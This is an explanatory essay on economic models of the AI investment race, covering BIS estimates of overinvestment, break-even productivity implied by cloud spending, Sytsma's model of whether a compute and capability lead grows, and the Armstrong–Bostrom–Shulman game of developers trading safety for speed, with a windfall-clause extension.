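In *The AI investment race*, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) finds overspending of this second kind. Rungcharoenkitkul is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. The model is a dynamic contest in which firms compete for a few dominant positions in a market where the winners take most of the revenue. A firm that invests more improves its own chance of winning one of these positions at its rivals' expense. Because each firm ignores its rivals' loss, the sector invests more than the technology's benefits to society justify.

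The firms also commit early to gain a head start, as in other capacity races, and fund their investments partly through debt and circular financing. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* describes circular financing as an arrangement in which a chip maker or cloud company takes a stake in an AI developer, and the developer commits to buying chips or computing power for several years. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends the money on the cloud company's computing power. The cloud company reports $10 billion in sales and can cite those sales when it borrows to build more, though no outside customer has yet paid anything. If the developer fails, the cloud company loses both its stake and a major customer.

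A firm that commits early knows less about future demand, and its debts do not shrink if revenue disappoints. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that the rush makes a bust more likely, and that a larger boom ends in a deeper bust. One reason, shown in the last column of the table above, is that the same disappointment costs more when firms have built more. Another is that AI hardware is specialised, so firms that have to sell it find few buyers. If buyers pay 60 percent of the original price, a firm that must raise $3 billion has to sell equipment that cost $5 billion. If several firms are selling and the price drops to 40 percent, it has to sell equipment that cost $7.5 billion, which pushes the price down further. These losses grow with debt, because firms have to repay lenders regardless of what the hardware sells for.

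Rungcharoenkitkul calibrated the model with company accounts and disclosed deals. Under a conservative baseline, firms invest about 1.5 times the socially efficient amount, so a third of the spending is excess. Where demand is less elastic, the ratio rises to about three and the excess to two-thirds. The estimate depends heavily on how much more computing customers would buy if it became cheaper, which is hard to measure while the services keep changing. A separate analysis of the financial links between firms finds that one firm's failure could spread to others, especially where a few firms dominate the network.

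The BIS's annual report uses the same model to compare two outcomes for total AI investment of $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion over 2025–30. In the first, AI earns the full expected revenue. In the second, its productivity is 50 percent lower and some of the financing unwinds. The sector's surplus, meaning revenue minus investment and debt service, falls as competition pushes investment up, and can become negative in the second outcome.

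The premise that a few firms will dominate is open to question. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, argue that economies of scale in AI models could lead to a concentrated market. But they also found that 16 developers had overtaken the original GPT-4 by November 2024, little more than a year after OpenAI had held a clear lead with it. According to the OECD, the number of developers at the frontier of quality and price rose from two to eight over three years, and a model typically stays at that frontier for only a few months. If firms recognise that no lead will last, they should spend less because the prize is smaller. They will have overspent by more than the model implies if they keep racing for dominance that none of them achieves. Even if AI developers keep overtaking each other, a few owners of data centres could still become dominant.

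The BIS report compares the AI boom with the American canal boom of the 1830s, the British railway mania of the 1840s, the electrification boom of the 1920s and the dotcom boom. Each began with a real technological advance and ended with a collapse in investment and a recession. These cases show that a useful technology does not protect investors from a bust, but because all four ended in one, they cannot be used to estimate how often investment booms do. PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust* also quotes remarks in which Rungcharoenkitkul accepts that demand for AI could justify a substantial expansion of computing power. An earlier BIS bulletin, *Financing the AI boom* (2026), judged the risks to the economy and the financial system to be moderate, provided that AI firms met high earnings expectations.

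### Spending in 2025 and 2026

The largest cloud and internet companies have increased their investment very quickly. The table combines figures from *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) with the October 2026 guidance that Fitzgerald collected. The paper's figures come mostly from company filings.

| Capital spending, $ billion | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 guidance |
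|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 220 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 31 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Total | 150 | 219 | 360 | 720–740 |

Microsoft's figures through 2025 are for fiscal years ending in June, which somewhat exaggerates the latest increase. The totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, and more than $515 billion in the first nine months of the year.

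Wachter and Wachter, who add Oracle to the group, put the five companies' 2025 spending at about 1.2 percent of US GDP, compared with a peak of 1.5 percent for telecommunications investment in the late 1990s. Before the latest guidance, they forecast 2.4 percent for 2026. The comparison is approximate because the companies also invest outside the United States. Debt has also become more important, with the same five companies adding about $350 billion of it in five years, according to a Bloomberg report cited by PYMNTS.

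If the BIS ratio of 1.5 applied to the four companies' spending guidance for 2026, roughly $240 billion of that spending would be excess. At a ratio of three, nearly $490 billion would be. These amounts show only how much the estimated excess depends on the model's assumptions, since no one can determine the efficient level of spending from spending data alone.

The simple contest does not predict that companies will all raise their spending in reaction to one another. With a fixed prize and five equal firms, a firm whose rivals spend one dollar more in total should cut its own spending by almost 40 cents, because winning has become more expensive. With two equal firms, a small increase by one should leave the other's spending unchanged. For all the firms to spend more at once, they must have come to value the prize more, or extra compute must now have more effect on who wins. So even if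 a contest explains why spending is high relative to the prize, much of the growth in spending must have another cause, such as higher expectations for AI.

### Expected productivity as an alternative

Wachter and Wachter calculate how much more productive AI would have to become for the investment to break even. In their model, doubling the AI sector's productivity doubles the amount of capital worth owning. They assume that AI capital loses a quarter of its value each year and that the five companies' $155 billion of investment in 2022 only replaced what had worn out. The starting stock was therefore $620 billion. If productivity is then multiplied by m, the investment needed over the four years from 2024 to 2027, in billions of dollars, is

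155 + 620 × (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × 620 × m

The first term replaces a year's wear on the old stock, the second expands the stock, and the third replaces three years' wear on the larger stock. Actual and projected investment for those years comes to $2,452 billion, which gives m = 2.7. Even without a further jump in productivity, this would add about 5 percent to GDP by 2030 and raise the AI sector's share of output from about 3 percent to 8 percent. More than half the investment goes to replacement, so the result depends on how long the equipment lasts. With a life of six years instead of four, the same method gives m = 2.3.

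The 2.7 multiple is the jump managers would have to expect for their spending to make sense, assuming they are not overbuilding to beat each other. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that firms may be mistaken about the technology or may overinvest because each hopes to win most of the market. To address the second concern, they repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The multiples then range from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, and Wachter and Wachter conclude that the implied jump is large even for individual firms.

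This check does not remove the effect of rivalry. A company that expects to take its competitors' customers will invest more even if the technology does not improve, and its optimism will appear in the calculation as higher productivity. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* similarly objects that the implied gain is too high if firms are building to preempt their rivals.

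Combining the two models gives a rough estimate of how much overinvestment could matter. If only the efficient part of the spending reflects expected productivity, a BIS ratio of 1.5 reduces the implied multiple from 2.7 to about 1.9, and a ratio of three reduces it to about 1.2. Moderate overinvestment is therefore compatible with a belief that AI productivity has nearly doubled, but severe overinvestment would mean that the spending implies little productivity growth. The error could also run in the other direction, since firms with market power may hold back capacity to keep prices high, and their spending would then understate the productivity they expect.

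### What data could separate the explanations

Neither a crash nor a lasting boom would show whether the spending was a contest. A crash could follow from a contest or from an honest mistake about productivity, and in Rungcharoenkitkul's model a strong enough technology can sustain even excessive investment.

Sales figures are only slightly more helpful. Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, reported strong cloud growth at both companies in October 2026. But a cloud company's sales can include purchases by AI developers that are spending investors' money, sometimes the cloud company's own. Revenue from customers outside these arrangements, and how much of it remains as cash, would be more informative. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) similarly argues that the value of the boom depends on whether investment produces durable cash flow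 after depreciation, energy costs and competition.

Rental prices for chips provide some evidence against a glut today. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* reports rising rents even for Nvidia's older Hopper chips, whereas in an overbuilt market chips would stand idle and rents would fall. It also cites estimates that AI chips will take up 60 percent of the capacity of one of the most advanced production processes at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in 2026 and 90 percent in 2027. A chip shortage may therefore be keeping firms from building as much as they want. High rents do not prove that final customers want the output, because developers racing each other also rent chips. Rents will be a better test once chip production catches up with orders.

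The most direct evidence would be the source of a new data centre's revenue. If firms are responding to higher productivity, most of it should come from new uses of AI. In a contest, much of it should come from rivals' customers, as 44 cents of each extra dollar does in the five-firm example. Cloud companies could trace this in their own records, and outsiders might be able to infer it from accidental delays. In October, for example, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending guidance by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Suppose its rivals had spare capacity. If they won the business that Microsoft could not serve, the delayed capacity would mainly have shifted revenue between firms. If their sales did not rise, it would mostly have served new demand.

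## Whether a lead in compute and capability grows or shrinks

In the patent and capacity races, a lead grows or shrinks depending on how hard each firm chooses to work. A lead can also reinforce itself, because a developer with a better AI model sells more of it, learns from its use, spends the income on chips and uses the model to help design the next one. Copying by rivals counteracts these effects. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Sytsma, an economist at the American research organisation RAND, models these forces for two blocs of countries and derives the conditions under which a temporary lead becomes lasting dominance.

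The model assumes that AI can replace human workers in any task and stays under its owners' control, so it leaves out the possibility of catastrophe. An appendix covers the case where AI cannot fully replace people. This changes how quickly wider use of AI raises income, but a leader can still widen its lead.

### Three gaps and how they feed each other

Sytsma measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. The gap is 0 when the blocs are level, 0.69 when the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 when it has a hundred times as much. The capability gap x compares the quality of the two blocs' AI. The deployment gap z compares their labour per person, including AI workers. Suppose an AI worker does as much as a human. If the leader runs three AI workers per person and the follower runs one, the leader has 4 units of labour per person, the follower has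 2, and z is 0.69. The hardware gap h compares the blocs' capacity to run AI.

The leader starts with a temporary advantage in all three. Once that has faded, the gaps change each year by

x′ = s × x + β × min(z, h)

z′ = ρ × x − d × z − τ × max(z − h, 0)

h′ = μ × y − e × h

where y is the income gap. (Sytsma writes s, −d and −e as λ with three different subscripts.)

In the first equation, s is the effect of the capability gap on its own growth. It is negative if the follower catches up by copying, and at −0.14 half the gap disappears in five years. It is positive if better AI speeds up the leader's research enough to outweigh the copying. The second term represents learning by doing, in which the leader improves its AI by seeing it used. The leader learns only from AI that is running, so this term depends on the smaller of the deployment gap and the hardware gap.

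In the second equation, ρ is the extent to which better AI leads to wider use. The decay rate d reflects the follower's adoption of the same technology. Sytsma bases the range for d on smartphone adoption, which took about four years to rise from 10 to 50 percent. The τ term reduces deployment if it gets ahead of hardware.

In the third equation, μ measures how strongly a lead in income turns into a lead in hardware, and e measures how quickly the follower closes the hardware gap by building its own capacity.

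Income depends on capability, deployment and ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery. If capital adjusts quickly, y = x + z. If it adjusts slowly, the income gap is at first only 70 percent as large. A leader that is twice as productive then starts with about 1.6 times the follower's income, and this ratio rises toward 2 as the leader's capital builds up.

### When learning outpaces copying

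Suppose that hardware is plentiful and that the capability gap would shrink if left alone. Write a for −s, its rate of decay. The first two equations become

x′ = βz − ax

z′ = ρx − dz

The capability gap widens if z/x is above a/β, and the deployment gap widens if z/x is below ρ/d. Both can widen together only if a/β is less than ρ/d, which means

βρ > ad

The leader pulls away if learning from deployment, multiplied by deployment from quality, exceeds the product of the two decay rates. The two gaps then settle into a ratio at which both keep growing. Otherwise, they settle into a ratio at which both shrink. One of Sytsma's illustrative cases meets this condition and another does not.

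| Case | βρ | ad | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development flywheel | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | Gaps double about once a year |
| Scaling wall | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 | Gaps halve about every four years |

The capability gap decays by itself in both cases, so a leader can pull away even if AI does not speed up AI research. Whether a lead grows or disappears depends on how strong the loop is, regardless of the size of the head start.

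The leader and follower diverge extremely fast in this model because the gaps are logarithms, so doubling a gap squares the ratio between the two developers. In the flywheel case, the capability gap doubles every year. A leader that started out twice as capable as the follower would be 4 times as capable after one year, 16 times after two and 256 times after three. If the leader instead grew faster by a constant margin, the gap would rise by the same amount every year, and the ratio would go from 2 to 4 to 8.

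### How scarce hardware changes the race

The flywheel cannot sustain that pace because the leader's hardware falls behind. With μ at 0.1, as in Sytsma's example, the hardware gap would be little more than a fifth of the deployment gap. Hardware then limits how much AI the leader can run, and learning depends on h instead of z.

A slower loop takes over: income buys hardware, hardware runs more AI, the use of AI improves it, and better AI raises income. With quickly adjusting capital, the income gap is now x + h, so the hardware gap changes by μx − (e − μ)h. The reasoning about ratios applies again, and both gaps can grow together if

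βμ > a(e − μ)

The extent to which better AI leads to wider use, ρ, no longer appears, because demand makes no difference when there are no machines to meet it.

In the flywheel case, βμ is 0.09 and the other side of the inequality is 0.02, so the leader still pulls away, but the gaps take four and a half years to double instead of one. Scarcity reverses the outcome in a milder case that Sytsma calls the stable gap, where β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4, μ is 0.05 and all three decay rates are 0.15. The gaps would grow with plentiful hardware, since βρ is 0.08 and exceeds 0.0225, but they shrink with scarce hardware, since βμ is 0.01 and falls below 0.015. They take about 32 years to halve, though, so a follower might see little difference between this and a permanent lead.

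Scarce hardware therefore slows the leader at first, but protects its lead once it has become much richer than the follower. If the leader has a hundred times the follower's income and spends a tenth of it on hardware, its hardware spending is ten times the follower's entire income.

### The simulations

Nobody knows the values of most of these quantities, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly.

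| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Effect of the capability gap on itself, s | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| Learning from deployment, β | 0 to 1 |
| Deployment from quality, ρ | 0 to 1 |
| Decay of the deployment gap, d | 0.09 to 0.36 |
| Decay of the hardware gap, e | 0.10 to 0.37 |
| Hardware from income, μ | 0.003 to 0.1 |

Some of these ranges have an empirical basis. The range for e comes from how long it takes to build chip factories and data centres. The ranges for β and ρ have no empirical basis, and Sytsma made them wide to avoid ruling anything out.

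The next table gives the results for the shortest and longest head starts, in percent of runs.

| Head start | Capital | Gap closes | Gap grows, less than hundredfold by year 20 | Hundredfold income gap by year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6 | 16.4 | 62.0 |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2 | 21.4 | 58.4 |

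Between 20 and 24 percent of runs converge regardless of the head start, as expected from the two conditions. With a longer head start, a diverging gap starts out larger, so more runs reach a hundredfold gap within 20 years. To reach that gap from parity, the leader's income has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. In the middle group, the gap is still growing at year 20, but the leader's income is on average only about 30 percent above the follower's, which is hardly dominance.

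Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) had a positive s, meaning that the capability gap reinforced itself. These runs took about ten years on average to reach that gap, and the others took longer. The loop from income to hardware drove 80 of the other 82 runs, and the loop between learning and deployment drove 2. Pure flywheels are rare because hardware usually becomes scarce before the gap gets very large, as in the example above.

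### How much the sampled range decides

If s is positive, the capability gap grows even with every other loop switched off, so every run with a positive s diverges. Sytsma drew s uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, and this range alone guaranteed that about 62.5 percent of the runs would diverge.

The published counts allow a rough split between runs with positive and negative s. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive s, and 78 percent of those reached a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 with a negative s, more than half converged and between 5 and 6 percent reached a hundredfold gap. If the range of s had stopped at zero, about 5 percent of runs would have reached a hundredfold gap instead of 51 percent. The results depend heavily on the range chosen for s, so the percentages don't measure how likely dominance is. Sytsma presents them as conditional on the ranges, not as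 a forecast.

The upper limit of 0.50 deserves a closer look, since so much depends on it. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software has recently improved as much as if compute had doubled every six months, which is about 1.4 log units a year. Automating AI research might make this four times as fast, adding three times 1.4. Sytsma then assumes that half of software progress matters for capability and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives copying:

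0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

This is a speed at which the leader pulls ahead. In the equation, however, s multiplies the existing gap, so the leader pulls ahead faster as the gap widens. The two agree only when x is 1, meaning the leader is about 2.7 times as capable as the follower. If 0.53 instead widened the gap at a constant rate, and the gap also decayed at a rate of 0.15, the leader's capability would level off at about 34 times the follower's rather than pulling ahead for ever.

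### Denying hardware to the leader

Sytsma also tests whether a follower can still act once the leader's income is five times its own. The stronger of two policies, full-stack denial, combines controls on advanced chips with restrictions on the leader's supply chains and construction. At medium strength it cuts β and μ by a fifth, raises τ by 40 percent, lowers s by 0.04 and raises e by 0.02. The changes are half as large in the weak version and one and a half times as large in the strong version. The table gives the share of runs in which denial prevents a hundredfold gap by year 20, counting only runs that would otherwise have reached one.

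| Strength of denial | Self-reinforcing capability (s > 0) | No self-reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |

When strong denial doesn't prevent the hundredfold gap, it delays the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-reinforcement and 6.9 years without. The other policy is meant to keep the leader's AI out of third countries through procurement rules and technical standards. It prevents less than 1 percent of hundredfold gaps with self-reinforcement and at most 19 percent without. Strong denial works more often when it starts while the gap is still small, succeeding in about a quarter of the self-reinforcing runs.

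Denial works poorly against self-reinforcing capability mainly because Sytsma assumes it has so little effect on s. To make such a run converge, the policy has to push s below zero. If s were spread evenly between 0 and 0.50, lowering it by 0.02, 0.04 or 0.06 would do that in 4, 8 or 12 percent of runs, close to the 3.0, 6.2 and 11.5 percent in the table. The match is only approximate because some runs avoid the hundredfold gap by slowing down, while others keep diverging through the hardware loop. But it suggests that the result would change if AI-assisted research needed a great deal of compute for experiments, because taking away chips could then reduce s by much more than 0.06.

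The success of denial in the other column should also be treated with some caution, because it comes from only about 80 runs. Many of these were probably not far above the threshold for divergence, where a modest push is enough to turn a growing lead into a shrinking one.

A follower may find it hard to carry out such a policy. Short of sabotage, it would have to control some input that a bloc five times as rich could neither replace nor buy elsewhere. American restrictions on chip exports to China are the reverse case, with the leader limiting the follower. In the model, these restrictions would widen the hardware gap and, whenever hardware is scarce, the leader's advantage in learning.

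### A law of motion without choices

Sytsma's blocs have no payoffs and make no decisions. A lead in income turns into hardware at the same fixed rate whether the rival is close or far behind. The equations therefore describe only how the gaps change, and there is no equilibrium to solve for. The models of Budd, Harris and Vickers and of Hörner also track a gap between two players, but in those models the players choose their effort based on that gap.

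Developers' choices could widen or narrow the lead. A follower that expected to lose might quit, as in the patent races, and make the lead permanent even if every feedback loop was weak. It might instead mobilise. In the flywheel case with scarce hardware, the follower could stop the divergence by raising e from 0.2 to more than 0.55, which means halving the hardware gap every fifteen months instead of every three and a half years. That would be very expensive, but a government might pay if it saw permanent inferiority as the alternative. The leader might then spend more as well. The assumption that developers follow fixed rules is least believable when the gap is large, because the follower then has the most reason to abandon them.

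Copying could also become easier as the gap widens, since a follower that is far behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that the gap would then become very large but stay finite. Its size would depend on how quickly copying strengthens. As an illustration that leaves out learning from deployment, s could be 0.25 when the blocs are nearly level. If s falls by 0.25 for each unit of the gap, the gap stops growing at 1, where the leader is 2.7 times as capable as the follower. If s falls by only 0.05 per unit, the gap stops growing at 5, where the leader is almost 150 times as capable. The first lead would be substantial but far smaller than the hundredfold gaps in the simulation.

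### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

For s to be positive, the leader's better AI has to give it a research advantage that outweighs copying. AI that speeds up everyone's research equally gives it no such advantage. If the follower can rent the leader's model for its own research, much of the advantage disappears.

But the advantage need not be large. Sytsma assumes that the part of software progress that matters for capability is 0.7 log units a year, which doubles capability about once a year. Suppose the leader's AI model is 10 percent better than the follower's, each bloc uses its own model, and copying closes the gap at a rate of 0.15 a year. The leader then keeps its lead if its research goes just 2 percent faster. If the same relationship held over time, doubling capability would speed up research by about 15 percent, which a company could easily miss among the other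 things that affect its progress.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found some automation of components of AI research and development, with people still involved, but no significant end-to-end acceleration. In late November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to go further, calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor behind the company's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that he did not claim the process runs on its own.

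Both statements could be true. AI that tunes settings, generates training data and finds bugs can shorten the time between releases while slower steps, such as large training runs, still limit the overall pace. Release dates are also a poor measure of progress. Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, but they differed in their balance of speed and depth and were not successive advances.

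The October finding is hard to reconcile with Sytsma's upper limit for s, which assumes that research had already become four times as fast. It does not rule out a small positive s, and it is limited evidence about next year. In a July 2026 statement reprinted by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, employees of the main Western AI developers say the companies think they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories, who include chief scientists of several of these companies, add that the effect on the speed of progress is hard to predict. In Sytsma's model, s stays constant throughout a run, so the model cannot represent a race in which leads fade for some years and then begin to grow.

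### Copying and distillation

The early history of chatbots suggests that a lead in users does not guarantee a lead in capability. Korinek and Vipra report that in November 2024 OpenAI was still well ahead in users and revenue, but its lead in capability had become very small. In open-ended comparisons judged by people, its best model would be expected to beat Google's about 55 percent of the time and fourth-placed Anthropic's about 58 percent. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. In Sytsma's terms, OpenAI gained less by learning from its users than its rivals gained by copying and by doing their own research.

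This is only weak evidence about rival blocs, because most of these companies were American and could hire each other's staff and buy the same chips. AI was also much less useful for AI research then. But Korinek and Vipra list three Chinese developers, 01 AI, Zhipu AI and Qwen, among those ranking very close to the leaders, so the capability gap between the countries was also small, at least on this measure.

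A follower can catch up through distillation, which means training an AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. The follower gains some of the stronger model's capability without repeating the research behind it. In Sytsma's equations, distillation lowers s. If AI-assisted research alone would set s at 0.15 and other forms of copying lower it by 0.10, distillation must lower it by more than another 0.05 for the capability gap to shrink on its own.

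Distillation depends on access to the leader's outputs, so it gets easier as the leader deploys its AI more widely. What the follower learns from the leader's product then offsets some of what the leader learns from its users, which lowers the net value of β. But outsiders cannot distil a model that the leader keeps for its own researchers, and this internal use is what could make s positive. The two blocs' public models could therefore stay close in capability while the gap between their best research tools widened. Distillation also does not close the hardware gap, so a follower with an equally good model may still be limited to running far fewer copies of it.

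It is hard to tell how much distillation has narrowed the gap between American and Chinese AI, because better research in China, more chips and freely downloadable AI models would narrow it too. If American developers managed to block distillation and new Chinese models then fell further behind, distillation probably caused much of the earlier narrowing. If the gap kept closing, the Chinese developers' own research would be the more likely cause, and restricting access to American models would not preserve the lead.

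## The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model of cutting safety to win

Sytsma's equations leave out catastrophe, but the size of a lead also affects safety. A developer that is far ahead can take more precautions and still finish first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this idea as a game in *Racing to the Precipice*. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute released it as a technical report, and *AI & Society* published it in 2016. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* credits it with first formalising the race to the bottom on safety, and recent models such as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) build on it.

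### The rules of the race

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which it cannot change during the race, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' safety levels.

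A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a catastrophe, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds. The number e is enmity, which measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a catastrophe. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 regards a rival's victory as no better than a catastrophe. A team can be hostile to its rivals and still have low enmity if it considers a catastrophe much worse than a rival's victory. For example, if coming second is 10 worse than winning and a catastrophe is 100 worse, the team's enmity is only 0.1.

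Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Dropping all precautions adds only 1 to a team's score, so µ measures how much capability matters relative to safety. If µ is 0.5, a team that drops all precautions can overtake any fully careful team, but if µ is 6, most gaps in capability are too wide to close this way.

### When everyone knows who is ahead

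Suppose that all capabilities are public before the teams choose, and that the strongest team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s and wins, the second team expects (1 − e)s. To win instead, the second team would have to set its own safety just below s − Δ, which is also roughly what it would then expect to earn. Overtaking is not worthwhile if

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e

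The leader chooses the highest safety level that does not tempt the second team to overtake. That level is Δ/e, or 1 if the lead Δ is at least e.

For example, take two teams with capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0 and an enmity of 0.5. The lead is 0.2, so the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and the chance of catastrophe is 60 percent. The second team chooses a safety level of 0.2, which puts both scores at essentially 0.8, and the leader wins by a minimal margin. The leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the second team's is 0.2. The second team would also get about 0.2 if it cut safety slightly further and won, so it has no reason to.

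If both teams had chosen full safety, the leader would still have won, and the payoffs would have been 1 for the leader and 0.5 for the second team. But the second team could then have won by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, raising its expected payoff from 0.5 to about 0.8. The leader would have responded with a small cut to get back in front, and the teams would have kept cutting in turn until the leader's safety reached 0.4. The leader still wins after these cuts, but the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 60 percent.

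The formula Δ/e describes the safest equilibrium, but the game also has riskier ones. The second team never uses its AI, so it loses nothing by choosing a safety level below 0.2, and the leader would then have to cut safety further to stay ahead.

### Teams that know less

A team may not even know its own capability. It can count its staff and computers, but it may have no idea which research approach will work or how hard the problem is. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position.

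With nothing to tell them apart, all n teams choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the cut brings a gain of es × ε/µ. It also costs ε/n, because the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n and its AI is now less safe. The gain and the cost are equal when

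s = µ / (en)

or the teams choose full safety if this exceeds 1.

In the intermediate case, each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals'. The equilibrium safety level is then

s(x) = x / (1 + e(n − 1))

again with a maximum of 1. Stronger teams take more precautions because they are more likely to win without cutting corners. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, a team with capability 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.4, and a team with capability 1.2 chooses 0.8. The strongest team still wins, because it gives up only part of its advantage.

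Averaging over the teams' possible capabilities gives the overall chance of catastrophe. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to illustrative values.

| Enmity | µ | Teams | Catastrophe, no capabilities known | Catastrophe, own capability known | Catastrophe, all capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 0% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
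| 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 0% | 3.7% | 16% |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 0% | 6.7% | 33% |

The risk never falls when enmity between the teams increases, and it never rises when capability matters more to who wins. When µ is close to zero, winning depends almost entirely on how many precautions a team is willing to skip, so the teams take almost none.

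Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. When capabilities are public, more teams narrow the expected gap between the top two. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is high enough. Only weak teams then cut safety, and with five teams it is less likely that all of them are weak. The risk in the table therefore falls from 2.1 to 0.5 percent when enmity is 0.5. At an enmity of 1, µ = 6 is not high enough for the exception, because a team facing four rivals chooses full safety only if its capability is at least 5.

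Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and steering research towards approaches that offer little reward for taking risks. Splitting teams up would help only in special circumstances, and the new teams would have to avoid learning each other's capabilities.

### Why knowledge can make the race more dangerous

The race is safest when no team knows any capability, including its own. Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1. If they know nothing, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If each knows its own capability, a team with capability x chooses x/2, so the strongest possible team chooses 0.5 and every other team chooses less. Because strong teams use half their advantage for safety, all the scores fall within half the range. A small cut in safety is then twice as likely to move a team past its rival, so every team has more reason to make one.

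Letting teams also know their *rivals'* capabilities can raise or lower the risk, depending on the parameter values. Public information leads to catastrophe mainly when the top two teams are close in capability. If teams know only their own capability, the danger comes from a weak winner, which requires every team to be weak. As µ grows, the chance that the top two are close falls in proportion to 1/µ, while the chance that all n teams are weak falls in proportion to 1/µⁿ, so public information is riskier when µ is high. When µ is low, public information can be safer, because some teams discover that they are too far apart to compete. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, public information becomes riskier once µ exceeds about 1.67.

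This finding is an example of an information hazard, a harm that comes from spreading true information. It is not a general case for secrecy, since Armstrong and colleagues would encourage teams to share information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and they warn that secrecy can hinder agreements. The finding also concerns only information about capability before the race, not about how rivals behave during it.

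Public information is dangerous in the model largely because the highest score wins, however small the margin. Two teams with equal capability cut safety to zero and make a catastrophe certain, even at an enmity of 0.01, when coming second is only a hundredth as bad as a catastrophe. Real developers would behave this way only if they were extremely sure that a tiny advantage would decide the race.

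### Sharing the prize

Under a windfall clause, AI developers promise to donate much of any extremely large profits they make. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in 2020 to distribute the benefits of AI. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added it to the 2013 model and found that the clause could also make the race safer.

Suppose the winner donates a share τ of the prize, and that firms value a donated dollar at 1 − d of a dollar they keep. Winner and losers value the donation equally, so they compete only for the rest of the prize. The clause reduces enmity from e to

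e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

and multiplies the value of winning by 1 − τd. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, suppose the firms pledge half the prize and d is 0.2. Enmity falls to 0.28 and the leader's safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.72. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.65 even though it gives half the prize away, because it is much more likely to have a prize to share.

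Pledging the whole prize removes all enmity and makes full safety an equilibrium. Each firm then receives 1 − d. In a race between two firms with µ = 2 and e = 0.5, each firm expects a payoff of 0.58 without a clause, so before learning the capabilities it would agree to pledge everything if d is below 0.42. With five firms, the limit rises to 0.67, so they would accept even some donations that they liked less than a rival's victory. Bova and colleagues find more generally that firms can gain more from a clause when the race is more dangerous. The clause would take effect only once every firm had signed, so that no firm could benefit without joining.

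They also argue that firms would have no incentive to leave the clause once they learned each other's capabilities. That seems too optimistic, because a firm whose lead is at least e would choose full safety without any clause and so would only lose by donating. In the two-firm example, the leader is in this position 56 percent of the time. Firms would therefore need a way to hold a leader to its promise, but O'Keefe and colleagues had already warned that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

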